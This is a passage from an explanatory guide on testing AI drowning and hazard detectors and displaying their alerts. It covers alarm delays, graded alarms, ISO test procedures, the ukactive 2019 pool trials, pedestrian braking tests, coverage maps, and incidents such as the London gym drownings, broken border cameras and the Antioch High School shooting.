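**Requiring detections in several frames** before sounding the alarm filters out brief errors. Suppose the detector recognises a swimmer in trouble in 90% of frames and mistakes a shadow for a swimmer in trouble in 10%, with errors independent from frame to frame. If the alarm needs three detections in five frames, it catches 99% of the swimmers and rejects 99% of the shadows. If it needs all five, it catches only 59% of the swimmers. At ten frames a second, either rule adds at most half a second of delay. In practice, neighbouring frames are so alike that a shadow misidentified in one frame will probably be misidentified in all five, so the confirmation period has to be longer to give the scene time to change.

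Waiting longer before sounding an alarm could prevent many of the alarms that hospital staff ignore. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, describes a study by Görges and colleagues, who logged 1,214 alarms during 200 hours in an American intensive care unit. Staff acted on only 23% of them within five minutes. Many of the others stopped by themselves, and the researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the alarms that staff ignored or did not come for, while a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. Pierson asks whether such a delay would be safe, and suggests that alarms for events such as a stopped heart should still sound immediately.

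Pool staff have less time to spare. If a 19-second delay meant that they reached 85% of flagged swimmers in time instead of 95%, the joint miss rate would rise from 12% to 20%. One compromise is to vary the delay. *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays* (Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues, 2017) describes a delay for operating-theatre monitors that depends on how far a reading is outside its limit. A pool detector could sound at once for a motionless swimmer on the bottom and wait a few seconds for one floating face down.

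Buyers should ask what a supplier's stated delay includes. Har-El's *Subclause 6.4*, a web page on the medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, explains that staff who don't know about a delay may make wrong treatment decisions. It also explains that when breathing stops, the alarm delay doesn't include the time that must pass before the absence of breath counts as an event. A pool supplier that defined a hazard as ten seconds without movement could likewise leave those ten seconds out of its stated delay.

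**A context filter** suppresses alerts in situations that often cause false ones. Görges and colleagues considered filtering out alarms during routine care, such as washing a patient or clearing an airway. Together with the 19-second delay, this would have reduced the ignored and unanswered alarms from 934 to 274. The delay alone would have left about 308, so the filter added little, though it has the advantage that somebody is usually beside the patient then. At a pool, a filter is safest during a lesson with a teacher watching a small group, and most dangerous during a crowded session with inflatables, when false alarms are common but views are often blocked. If the filter suppressed the alerts for 5 of every 100 submersions, and the lifeguard caught the usual 60% of those, the joint miss rate would rise from 12% to about 14%.

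**A two-stage alarm** first alerts one person, who checks the camera image and sounds the full alarm if the hazard seems real. This lets the manager lower the threshold without disturbing everybody. Checking 30 first-stage alerts a day at ten seconds each would take five minutes. Suppose the lower threshold raises sensitivity to 90%. If the checker passed on every real hazard without delay, the joint miss rate would be 8.5%. If the checker wrongly dismissed one in 20 real hazards, and nobody looked at those swimmers again, the rate would be about 13%, slightly worse than with the original threshold.

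The checker also needs to be free to check, because the busiest students in Manzey and colleagues' study began ignoring alarms again. A safer design sounds the full alarm automatically after a few seconds unless the checker has confirmed that the swimmer is all right. An unanswered first alert then delays the full alarm by only those few seconds.

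## Testing for missed hazards before use

The example pool's miss rates have so far been assumptions. To measure the detector's real miss rate before relying on it, the manager has to stage hazards, for example by sinking a dummy to the pool floor or having a lifeguard pretend to drown. The measured rate depends on what counts as a detection, how many hazards the manager stages and how closely they resemble real ones.

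### Counting events, with a deadline

As in calibration, a tester should count events rather than video frames, with each staged hazard counted as one event. Ten 30-second drills at ten frames a second produce 3,000 frames. The same 90% detection rate across those frames could mean that the detector lost the dummy briefly in every drill, which does little harm, or that it missed the dummy for one entire drill, which could mean a death in real use.

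Each event also needs a deadline. Suppose the manager wants a rescuer to reach a swimmer within 60 seconds of the swimmer going under, and staff may need 25 seconds to notice the alarm and get there. The alert then has to come within 35 seconds, so an alert at 40 seconds counts as a miss. Recording the exact time of each alert lets the manager recalculate the miss rate later if staff turn out to be slower.

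Tests of pedestrian emergency braking, which brakes a car if the driver doesn't, show how much it matters that a detector responds in time. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports 20 night-time runs in which four cars travelling at 40 km/h approached a dummy crossing an unlit road. The cars warned the driver in 17 runs but avoided the dummy in only 12. In the other five runs with a warning, they braked too late and hit it at a reduced speed. Counting only detections would give a success rate of 85%, but the cars avoided the dummy in only 60% of runs.

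### How many hazards to stage

If a detector misses a share p of hazards, its chance of catching n independent hazards in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1% of hazards has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of catching 299 in a row, and a detector that misses more has a smaller chance. Catching all 299 therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 1%. As a rule of thumb, n hazards without a miss support a miss rate below about 3/n, also at 95% confidence.

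A single miss makes the test much longer:

| Miss rate to rule out | Hazards needed with no misses | Hazards needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 14% | 20 | 32 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If the lifeguard keeps watching, the example pool needs a detector that misses no more than 14% of hazards. Catching all 20 hazards in a test would be enough to show this, but many good detectors would fail that test. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would fail it 64% of the time.

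A longer test that tolerates some misses is fairer. If the manager stages 100 hazards and accepts up to 8 misses, a detector with a miss rate of 14% has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing, and one with a miss rate of 5% has a 94% chance. The manager has to set the number of hazards and the number of allowed misses before starting, because continuing to test until the result looks good makes a poor detector more likely to pass by chance. The test also has to use hazards that weren't used for calibration, since the detector's threshold may already be fitted to those.

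### Why repeats in one spot add little

The arithmetic is valid only if each hazard is an independent trial. Dropping a dummy ten times on the same tile under the same lamp produces ten nearly identical pictures, and the model will probably classify them all the same way.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective number of trials:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of drops, m is the number at each spot, and ρ measures how similar the results at one spot are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a tester makes 100 drops, ten at each of ten spots, and the detector catches them all. If ρ is 0, the result supports a miss rate below 3%. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 drops count as only about 18 independent drops, which support a miss rate below about 15%. If ρ is 1, they count as ten, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

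Car tests suggest that ρ can be high. When AAA repeated its night test with the dummy in a road worker's high-visibility clothing, one car hit the dummy in all five runs, two avoided it in all five, and the fourth avoided it in three. A buyer can learn more from those 20 runs about these four cars than about cars in general.

Different spots in one pool also share cameras, water and lighting, so a supplier who wants to claim a miss rate for pools in general has to test in many pools. The manager of the example pool needs the miss rate for only that pool and can stage every hazard there, provided that the spots, times of day and numbers of swimmers vary.

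### The international test for pool detectors

ISO 20380, *Public swimming pools* (2017), defines a detection as recognising a stationary solid mass that has been fully immersed on the bottom for a prolonged time. The supplier sets the alarm time at up to 15 seconds, and staff can't change it.

ukactive describes the test procedure. With no swimmers in the area, clear water and artificial light at least as bright as the supplier has specified, testers place a dummy in the centre of each square of a grid. The dummy is 65 to 100 cm long, weighs 4 to 10 kg and wears a woman's dark one-piece swimsuit. A tester starts a stopwatch when it lies still. An alert counts only if it comes within two seconds of the set time, before or after, and the detector passes if at least 80% of the placements count.

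A detector tested in a 25-by-17-metre pool can fail at ten of the 54 test squares and still pass. If the results at different squares were independent, a detector with a true success rate of 75% would pass about one time in six.

ISO also limits false alarms to an average of five a day for each pool basin, measured over 30 days of public opening. The limit doesn't apply during activities such as aqua-aerobics or sessions with play structures, so staff at a pool that runs these daily may hear more than five a day. In a separate test, a swimmer stands still at five places in shallow water for up to 40 seconds, and the detector passes if it wrongly reacts at no more than two of them.

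The ISO 20380 test starts timing only once the swimmer has sunk and is lying still. If a swimmer struggles for 40 seconds and takes another five to sink and lie still, a detector with a 15-second alarm time will sound a minute after the trouble began and still pass. ISO also acknowledges that these systems may miss people floating on or just below the surface, so certification gives a pool manager little evidence that a detector will notice a child floating face down.

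Germany's 2019 guideline, DGfdB R 94.15, supplements the international test with one under working conditions. According to ukactive, testers stage hazards in a pool with swimmers in it, using a person or a dummy with movable limbs, dressed in a costume that contrasts as little as possible with the floor or wall. The detector has to find 90% of the staged hazards and give no alarms when tested with people who are not in trouble. The guideline allows a longer detection time, on the grounds that the software may need it in a busy scene and that the extra delay doesn't worsen a casualty's prospects. It sets no minimum number of swimmers, so one operator could test in a nearly empty pool and another in a crowded one.

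### The 2019 tests of four pool detectors

ukactive's researchers ran the ISO test in 2019 at four 25-metre pools, each with a different detector. They then repeated it with at least ten swimmers in the water, and did both again with a more lifelike dummy the size of an eight-year-old.

| Test | Placements | Alert within 2 seconds of the set time | Alert within 15 seconds | Alert within 30 seconds |
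|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dummy, empty pool | 192 | 46% | 70% | 84% |
| Standard dummy, with swimmers | 96 | 36% | 41% | 81% |
| Child-sized dummy, empty pool | 192 | 48% | 69% | 85% |
| Child-sized dummy, with swimmers | 96 | 22% | 33% | 66% |

Under the standard's rule, the detectors together scored 46% in the first test, far below the 80% pass mark. They did better than this score suggests, because at least 51 of the 72 alerts that came within 30 seconds but outside the two-second window were too early. The testers also had to judge by eye when the dummy had stopped moving, which could easily shift a time by a second or two. With five seconds allowed on either side, the score would have been 80%.

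The two-second rule is a poor measure of misses, because a swimmer on the bottom is better served by an early alert than by one that arrives exactly when the supplier promised. The rule does show whether a detector keeps to its promised delay, and one that doesn't may give more false alarms. For judging safety, the 30-second column is more useful. By that measure, the detectors missed 31 of 192 dummies, or 16%.

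Detection was slower with swimmers in the water, which the 30-second column doesn't show. The standard dummy was still found about as often, but the share found within 15 seconds fell from 70% to 41%. Timing errors also went from mostly early to mostly late. In the empty pools, 51 alerts were two to five seconds early and 14 were two to five seconds late. With swimmers present, 2 were early and 22 were late.

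The results with the child-sized dummy show why a tester should combine difficult conditions instead of changing one at a time. Using the smaller dummy in an empty pool made no difference to the share found within 30 seconds, and adding swimmers around the larger dummy made little difference. Doing both cut the share from about 85% to 66%. If the example pool's lifeguard watches as carefully as before and deals with 95% of flagged swimmers, a drop in sensitivity from 84% to 66% raises the joint miss rate from 11% to 17%. Ten swimmers is also a small number for these pools, which could each have admitted more than 100 at three square metres of water per person, a common starting point for setting a pool's capacity.

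The averages also hide large differences between pools. In the first test, the share of dummies found within 30 seconds ranged from 62% to 100%. With swimmers and the standard dummy, it ranged from 46% to 100%. ukactive had agreed with the manufacturers not to publish results for individual systems, so a buyer can't tell which detector did badly or whether the detector or the pool was at fault.

The detectors did worse in the corners of the pool. With swimmers present, they found the standard dummy in 9 of 16 corner placements and the child-sized one in 25 of 64. (The percentages printed in the report don't match these counts.) They also did worse when the dummy lay on the slope between the shallow and deep ends. The ISO grid doesn't include separate corner tests, so a detector can pass without anyone knowing whether it works there.

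The results for skin tone and clothing are harder to interpret:

| Child-sized dummy | Found within 30 seconds, empty pool | Found within 30 seconds, with swimmers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin, dark shorts | 88% | 92% |
| Dark skin, light shorts | 83% | 67% |
| Light skin, dark shorts | 81% | 58% |
| Light skin, light shorts | 90% | 46% |

The detectors found the palest dummy most often in empty pools, but only half as often as the darkest when swimmers were present. Low contrast with the mostly white pool floors might explain the second result, but not the first. ukactive reasonably concluded that neither skin tone nor clothing had a consistent effect, though the tests were too small to rule one out. Each figure in the last column comes from 24 placements, six in each of four pools, so a temporary problem at one pool could account for much of the difference. The researchers also couldn't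 find a dark-skinned dummy to buy, so they covered a light one in dark clothing. Future testers could learn more by changing the dummy at random between placements, so that changes in the light or the crowd don't coincide with changes of clothing.

These results are seven years old and shouldn't be used to predict how a current system will perform. Suppliers have since changed their products. Lynxight's *Prevention over detection*, a supplier's guide for buyers, describes systems that flag distress earlier, while the swimmer is still at or near the surface. The conditions that caused difficulty in 2019 are still worth testing.

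### Testing for the earlier signs of drowning

A detector that looks for distress at the surface needs a different test from one that looks for a body on the bottom. ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026) is a draft of such a test, to be numbered ISO 20288. It covers three kinds of behaviour:

- **Submersion with struggle:** the person stays within two metres and goes under at least three times in 45 seconds, for at least 20 seconds in total.
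- **Submersion without struggle:** the person sinks and stays under for 30 seconds.
- **Inactivity at the surface:** the person floats face down without apparent movement for up to 45 seconds.

Testers divide the pool into four-metre squares and stage one behaviour in each, with a trained person or a dummy. A person can imitate a struggle far better than a dummy on a rope. The detector must recognise at least 80% of the staged hazards overall and 60% of each kind. The draft allows up to 15 false notifications a day for each pool basin, three times the limit in ISO 20380, presumably because a struggling swimmer is harder to tell from a playing one than a body on the bottom is.

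Setting a minimum for each behaviour is an improvement because a high average can't completely hide a weakness, but each behaviour gets few tests. A pool with 24 squares would have eight tests of each behaviour if the tester divided the tests equally, as the draft recommends. A detector could miss three of the eight struggling swimmers, detect everyone else and pass. Five detections out of eight are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true sensitivity as low as 29%. The draft's strict minimum is even weaker because it requires only one test of each behaviour.

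The time limits are also generous. An alert can come 50 seconds after a struggling swimmer first goes under and still count as a success, but research that Laxton and Crundall cite suggests that a struggling child may go under and not resurface within 20 to 30 seconds. A manager can use the draft's three behaviours with a shorter deadline. Parts of the December 2025 draft were still undecided, so ISO may change these figures.

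### Accuracy figures in published research

Suppliers may cite published research instead of site tests. *Advances in Machine Learning Paradigms for Reliable Swimming Pool Drowning Detection* (Chepkorir, Orowe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 studies of drowning-detection models from 2019 to 2025. Average accuracy was 90.9% across the 17 studies that reported it.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. Where hazards are rare, a detector that never sounds can still have high accuracy. A buyer needs to know the detector's sensitivity, the share of real hazards it detects, which researchers in this field call recall. Only 10 of the 30 studies reported it, and one study reported how long the model took to respond.

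The test data were often just as poor. Only one study validated its system under real working conditions, and none tested its model on a second dataset. Twenty-four didn't make clear whether their data were real or simulated. Reported sample sizes ranged from 17 samples to 8,572 images, and even thousands of images may come from a handful of staged drownings. Fewer than a tenth of the studies dealt with glare, crowding or swimmers blocking one another from view. The highest accuracy, 100%, came from a small study of a radio tag that swimmers wear.

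Chepkorir and colleagues rated 29 of the 30 studies as having a high risk of bias. Their checklist was designed for medical prediction models, and some of its criteria may not suit cameras, but the missing sensitivity figures and site tests would be a problem under any checklist. The models may still work well, but the research gives a pool manager almost no basis for estimating how many swimmers they would miss.

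### What braking tests add

Car testing is further ahead because independent bodies buy the cars, run the same test on each and publish results by model. Their tests show how much a result can depend on conditions that a supplier might leave out.

Hazard detectors should be tested in the conditions where most deaths happen. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads (Claims Journal, *IIHS*, 2025). A daytime test would not have revealed this weakness, and about 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to AAA.

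IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that more than half of the first 23 vehicles tested earned only a basic score or no credit. Cars have improved since. None of the four models that AAA tested at night in 2019 braked for a pedestrian dummy in any run, while their successors avoided it in 12 of 20 runs in 2025. Public ratings may have encouraged this improvement, since IIHS now requires a good score in its pedestrian test for its highest award.

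Clothing designed to make people visible to drivers apparently made them harder for two of three cars' automatic braking systems to recognise in a study that the institute published in January 2025. The cars drove at 25 mph towards a dummy in various outfits and under various levels of street lighting. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025) reports that a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy every time it wore reflective strips, whatever the lighting. The Honda also hit it every time it wore a reflective jacket. A Subaru Forester stopped in every run but one.

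AAA's later tests, which used the full shirt and trousers of an American road worker, gave mixed results at night:

| Car | Avoided dummy in ordinary clothes | Avoided dummy in high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Averaged across the four cars, the clothing made almost no difference, but the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs at the dummy in high-visibility clothes. The drop from two successes to none could be chance, though the institute had already seen another Honda fail with reflective clothing, which makes a real effect more believable. Averaging results across cars can therefore obscure a danger that one model poses to road workers.

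The Tesla avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes four times out of five at night but only three times by day. In the daytime runs, its automatic brakes never engaged, and it avoided the dummy only because it slowed when the driver lifted off the accelerator. Testers would have missed this if they had assumed that a detector that works at night also works by day.

These findings apply directly to cameras that watch for workers near forklifts or excavators, because many of those workers wear high-visibility clothing. A site manager should test such a camera after dark, under the site's own lights, with the clothing its workers wear. Similarly, the institute's night rating for a car that relies on cameras covers only models with the same headlights as the car tested, according to *IIHS pedestrian detection systems in most mid-size vehicles fail after dark*. A pool detector's test result is likewise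 valid only for the lighting used in the test.

### A test plan for the example pool

The manager can now turn the 100 staged hazards into a plan:

| What to vary | How |
|---|---|
| Position | At least 50 different spots, including every corner, the slope and the steps, with no spot used more than twice |
| Crowding | At least half of the hazards during busy sessions |
| Light | Low sun, overcast daylight and evening lighting |
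| Body | A child-sized dummy and trained adults |
| Clothing | Dark colours, and colours close to that of the pool floor |
| Behaviour | Lying on the bottom, floating face down and struggling |

Nobody could test every combination, so the tester should draw combinations at random and then add more of the ones likely to be dangerous. If 40 of the 100 hazards involve a child-sized dummy in a busy session, missing 3 or fewer of those would support a miss rate below 20% for that group. This limit is weaker than the overall result, but the test would probably have exposed the drop that ukactive saw. If difficult hazards are more common in the test than in real emergencies, the overall miss rate will look worse than it is, which is the safer error.

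The plan is practical because testing 100 hazards should take three or four hours of pool time, spread over several days. This estimate is based on ukactive's full ISO test, which took about four people 90 minutes to two hours. During busy sessions, one person in the water can move the dummy while the others time the alerts. Extra lifeguards should watch the real swimmers throughout, because staff who know about the test may mistake a real alarm for part of it.

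False alarms need a separate trial, because a few hours of drills can't show how often the detector will sound on an ordinary day. The manager can run it for a month of normal opening, including aqua-aerobics and inflatable sessions, while the lifeguards work as if it weren't there. The alarm threshold has to be the same in both trials. Otherwise a supplier could pass by lowering it for the drills and raising it for the month, and the manager would have no evidence that either setting passes both tests.

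## Showing certainty, doubt and blind spots to the people on duty

Lifeguards need to know where to look when an alarm sounds, how likely it is to be real, and, when there is no alarm, whether the detector is still monitoring the whole pool. A detector must therefore signal three things: a hazard is likely, a hazard is possible, or part of the pool is not being monitored. A single alarm sounds the same for a doubtful detection as for a near-certain one, and it stays silent both when a camera has failed and when the pool is empty.

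### Grading the alarm by likelihood

A graded alarm has two or more thresholds. At the example pool, a score above the lower threshold could trigger an amber warning, and a score above the higher one a red alarm. Staff would get as many alerts as with a single alarm set at the lower threshold, but they would know which were more likely to be real.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a graded alarm in 1988. People did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal", and the alarm, part of a simulated monitoring system, showed how likely a signal was. It helped them divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. But only four people took part, and the graded alarm helped more than an ordinary one only when they were busy.

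A larger experiment used the simulated chemical plant from research by Manzey and colleagues. Sixty people ordered chemicals while an automatic monitor checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. Half the people got a red alarm for every alert. For the other half, the monitor divided the same alerts into 16 red alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 amber warnings that the product was "possibly" faulty.

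| | Single alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to check: acted on the alert | About 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Able to check: checked first | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Able to check: acted without checking | 1% | 1% | 63% |

People who couldn't check made fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarm, but the type of alarm made no difference to accuracy among those who could. Both groups completed more orders with the graded alarm. A lifeguard can usually check by looking at the water, so a graded alarm at a pool may save time more than it prevents mistakes.

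### When people ignore the lower grade

The people who couldn't check ignored more than two thirds of the amber warnings, which can mean missing real faults. In a follow-up experiment with 60 students, none of whom could check, 88% of the red alarms and 29% of the amber warnings were true when the system used both. Because there were about three times as many amber warnings, roughly half of the faulty products that the system flagged got only an amber warning. Using two grades was not significantly better than using a single alarm with the same lower threshold.

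Adding a yellow grade below amber helped people tell faulty products from sound ones, but 10 of the 14 people who had it ignored nearly all the yellow warnings. People and the system together missed the fewest faults when there was a single alarm with a higher threshold. That system missed more faults on its own, but 69% of its alarms were true and people acted on nearly all of them.

This is not a good reason for a pool to have one strict alarm. A strict alarm could be right so often because 30% of the products were faulty. Hazards at the example pool are so rare that raising the threshold would add misses, and the alarm still wouldn't usually be right.

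Whether graded alarms help at the pool depends on how staff respond to amber warnings. Suppose that out of 100 submersions, the detector gives a red alarm for 50, an amber warning for 30 and nothing for 20. Staff reach 95% of the red-alarm swimmers in time, and the lifeguard catches 60% of those the detector misses.

| Type of alarm | Response to alerts | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 95% | 12% |
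| Single, after many false alarms | 80% | 24% |
| Graded | 95% for red, 80% for amber | 17% |
| Graded | 95% for red, 31% for amber | 31% |

If false alarms have already reduced the response to a single alarm to 80%, grading the alerts helps as long as staff reach more than 55% of the amber-warning swimmers in time. If staff still respond well to every alarm, grading can only do harm, because it gives them a reason to take some alerts less seriously.

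There is little evidence from working systems. The Swedish emergency departments described earlier graded alarms by how serious a problem was, not how likely it was to be real. Still, staff there responded much more slowly to less severe alarms, which shows how long a lower-grade alarm can wait for a response. In their cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no clear benefit from having more than one alert level.

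A manager who wants two grades of warning should attach an action to each, such as "look now" for amber and "go now" for red. If the swimmer stays still, the amber warning should turn red automatically after a few seconds, so that ignoring it delays the rescue rather than preventing it. Tests with staged hazards should include some that trigger only amber, and somebody should record whether the lifeguard looks.

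### Showing confidence as a number

A system can also show how its confidence changes. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its current confidence. Those who saw its current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

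Such a display is less promising at a pool. Raw scores can be badly wrong, as the section on calibration explains, and an accurate probability would be tiny because hazards are rare. A lifeguard who saw "0.01%" beside an alert might not get up, even though the alert was well worth checking.

Staff also need to know how reliable the detector is in general, and the reliability figure they are given affects how they behave. In Du, Huang and Yang (2019), *Not all information is equal*, 60 people steered simulated drones while an automated detector looked for threats in the drones' photographs. One group learned how often the detector's alerts and silences were correct. Another learned what share of threats it caught and what share of safe scenes it did not flag. A third learned only how often it was right overall.

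Du and colleagues studied how people used two threat detectors. When the less reliable one was silent, it was correct 92% of the time. People told this figure trusted the silence without looking in 84% of cases, compared with 38% for those told the share of threats it caught and 47% for those told its overall accuracy. Detection accuracy was similar in all three groups, but people who checked more steered worse. The researchers therefore advise against telling people the share of threats caught.

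For lifeguards, the opposite advice seems better, because watching the water is their main job, whereas checking was a distraction from steering. A manager who told staff that the detector's silence is correct 99.98% of the time, as in the first section's example, would encourage them to stop looking. "It misses about one swimmer in five" is a more useful warning, and the manager should take the figure from tests at that pool.

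### Heatmaps, commands and the content of an alert

Some systems try to explain a result with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants judged each image unaided, then with a heatmap. Later they saw the AI's yes-or-no answer for the whole examination and its confidence as a percentage.

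| | Unaided | After heatmap | After yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52% correct | 53% | 61% |
| Abnormality present | 63% | 59% | 70% |
| AI's answer wrong | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The heatmap didn't help overall, and it seems to have made people miss more abnormalities. But the study can't show that a yes-or-no answer is better, because that answer always came last, after people had seen the images again. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. In one case it gave a wrong answer with 99.3% confidence, and displaying that percentage would have made the answer more persuasive.

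Designers also have to choose whether an alert describes the situation or tells people what to do. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icy conditions with a display of the aircraft's status, a display of commands, or neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no display, especially if the display gave commands. A lifeguard can more easily notice a mistake in a pool alert that describes a motionless swimmer than in one that orders a rescue from a particular lane.

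An alert should include a place, an image and a reason. The nurses' phones in Bonafide and colleagues' study gave only the place. A pool alert could name the area in words that staff already use, show a picture with a box around the swimmer, and give a reason such as "no movement on the bottom for 12 seconds". Unlike a heatmap, the box shows the lifeguard where to look. The reason gives the lifeguard something specific to check and makes a false alarm easier to understand.

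The sound should start before the picture loads, because the lifeguard can begin looking without the picture. The picture is also a few seconds old when it appears, and the swimmer may have drifted. It should show the lifeguard which part of the water to look at, not keep them watching a screen.

### How a detector can tell that it can't see

Software can check whether a camera still has a good view by comparing its current picture with one taken when the view was good. Tile lines and lane markings should appear in the same places and look equally sharp. Blurred lines suggest a dirty lens, condensation or cloudy water, and lines in the wrong place suggest that somebody has knocked the camera. Software can also measure how much of the picture is too dark or too bright with glare to show detail.

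These checks won't reveal every blind spot. In a crowded session, one swimmer may hide another even when the lens is clean and the water is clear. The software could estimate which parts of the pool floor have been hidden from view for the last ten seconds and report them.

A **heartbeat signal** is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If the camera sends one every two seconds and the pool's alarm unit raises a fault after five missed messages, staff learn of a failure within about ten seconds. A camera may keep sending heartbeats after the model has crashed or the picture has frozen, so the software should send one only when the model has finished processing a new image. A ticking clock on the staff's screen lets them notice if the screen itself freezes.

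*Next-Generation swimming pool drowning prevention strategy integrating AI and IoT technologies* (Kao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a drowning alarm based on the same principle. Swimmers wear Bluetooth tags that regularly signal to a scanner. If a swimmer stays underwater too long, the scanner loses the signal and the alarm sounds. A flat battery would presumably set it off too, which is a nuisance but much safer than a tag failing unnoticed.

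A **coverage map** shows staff where the detector is working. The manager divides a plan of the pool into squares and marks those where the detector found staged hazards in time. When a camera fails a check, the software turns the squares that depend on it grey and labels them "not monitored". The map should also mark what each lifeguard can't see from the chair, because nobody is watching a grey square in a lifeguard's blind spot.

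Where the detector is working, "monitoring" is a more accurate label than "no hazard", because the detector misses some hazards in plain view. If the screen has no recent information about an area, it should default to "not monitored" instead of keeping the area's last status.

### A broken camera at a London gym

On 1 June 2018, Catherine Gibbon had an epileptic seizure while swimming at a gym in central London. The pool had no lifeguard or AI detector, only four cameras and a monitor at reception. One camera had been broken for eight days. *Regulation 28* (Hassell, 2019), a coroner's report intended to prevent further deaths, states that the gym had taken no alternative measures. Three minutes and 20 seconds after the seizure began, Gibbon floated into the broken camera's area and disappeared from the monitor. She had been face down for about ten minutes when another gym member saw her,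 and she died the next day.

Although one camera was broken, the others had Gibbon in view for more than three minutes. The jury said the main contributing factor was inadequate supervision and observation of the monitors, according to Camden New Journal's *Coroner hears of CCTV 'blind spots' in leisure centre pool deaths* (2018). Nobody had told the receptionist how often to look at the monitors or what to look for, and she thought the pictures were too small. A drowning detector might have noticed Gibbon while she was in view. After she drifted out of view, it would have raised no alarm, and staff would have needed a warning about the broken camera to know that the lack of an alarm didn't mean swimmers were safe.

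A camera can also pass every technical check and still be unable to see a casualty. The same coroner investigated the death of Kamal Al-Hirsi, a cleaner who sank in another London gym's pool in 2017 after his heart rhythm failed. Hassell (2018), in *Regulation 28*, reports that the camera could not see underwater and had a blind spot in the part of the pool nearest to it. The monitor was behind the receptionist's head. Ten months later, the gym had still not considered moving the monitor or adding a camera, though it later commissioned more cameras. Placing a dummy on the pool floor would have exposed the problem immediately, even though a heartbeat signal would have shown the camera as working.

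According to *Regulation 28* (Beasley-Murray, 2015), the operators of an Essex hotel where two people drowned relied on cameras that nobody was monitoring. When the cameras became unavailable, the hotel put nothing in their place.

### Failed cameras on the US border

About 150 of the 500 cameras in the US Border Patrol's main system on the southern border weren't working, according to an internal memo that NBC News reported on in October 2024. The memo blamed the Federal Aviation Administration, which repairs the cameras, for failing to meet the Border Patrol's needs, according to KYMA's *30% of U.S. border cameras are broken, according to a memo*. Equipment failures like these prevent an AI model from detecting anything through the affected cameras, even if the model makes no recognition errors.

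Congressman Pappas (2024) wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security that the agency did not know when the cameras had stopped working. On the same day, Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024), who led a House committee and two of its subcommittees, wrote that unnamed sources had told them over 66% of cameras in an upgraded part of the system had failed. Some towers had reportedly been out of service for more than a year. The committee's figure covers a different set of cameras from the memo's 30%, so the two don't contradict each other.

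Green and colleagues also asked for the upgraded system's "Daily Availability Reports". If these existed, somebody was already recording outages in at least part of the network. Fault records improve safety only if the people who depend on the cameras see them and someone has a deadline for repairs.

Blind spots matter even more when people can exploit them. The digital-rights group EFF, a longstanding critic of border surveillance, cites a government-funded study of a different set of towers in which an official said migrants had begun to walk around the area the towers covered. A security team should therefore give its guards an accurate coverage map but keep it from the public. A pool has less reason to keep its map secret, because swimmers in trouble aren't trying to avoid detection.

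### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria, then killed himself. The school had gun-detection software from Omnilert. The next day, a school district spokesman said the AI had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

The district and the company disagree about why. The district says the shooter was too far from the cameras. In a statement to WPLN News for *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert says the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One was in the cafeteria but was pointing at a different part of the room. Omnilert adds that the same camera later detected police officers' guns, which it takes as proof that the software was working.

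Omnilert has an interest in this account, because a student who survived the shooting is suing the company. The detection of police guns suggests that the software was running, but it doesn't establish where the camera was pointing or how small a gun the system could recognise. On either account, the detector could not protect the place where the shooting happened. Staff would have known this beforehand if they had seen a map of the cafeteria with most of it marked "not monitored".

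Even full coverage might not have prevented the shooting. Omnilert believes the gun was hidden until the attack began, so an alert would have come too late to stop the first shot, although it might have brought help sooner.

Price may encourage partial coverage. Education Week (2025) reports that Omnilert charges $500 a year for each camera stream, with discounts for wider use. Before discounts, a school with 100 cameras would pay $50,000 a year to cover them all and $12,500 to cover a quarter. Covering a quarter can be reasonable if the school picks the cameras carefully and tells staff which areas it has left out. The Nashville district has since added the software to more cameras and installed a second weapons-detection system in its middle and high schools.

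### What to do when cover is lost

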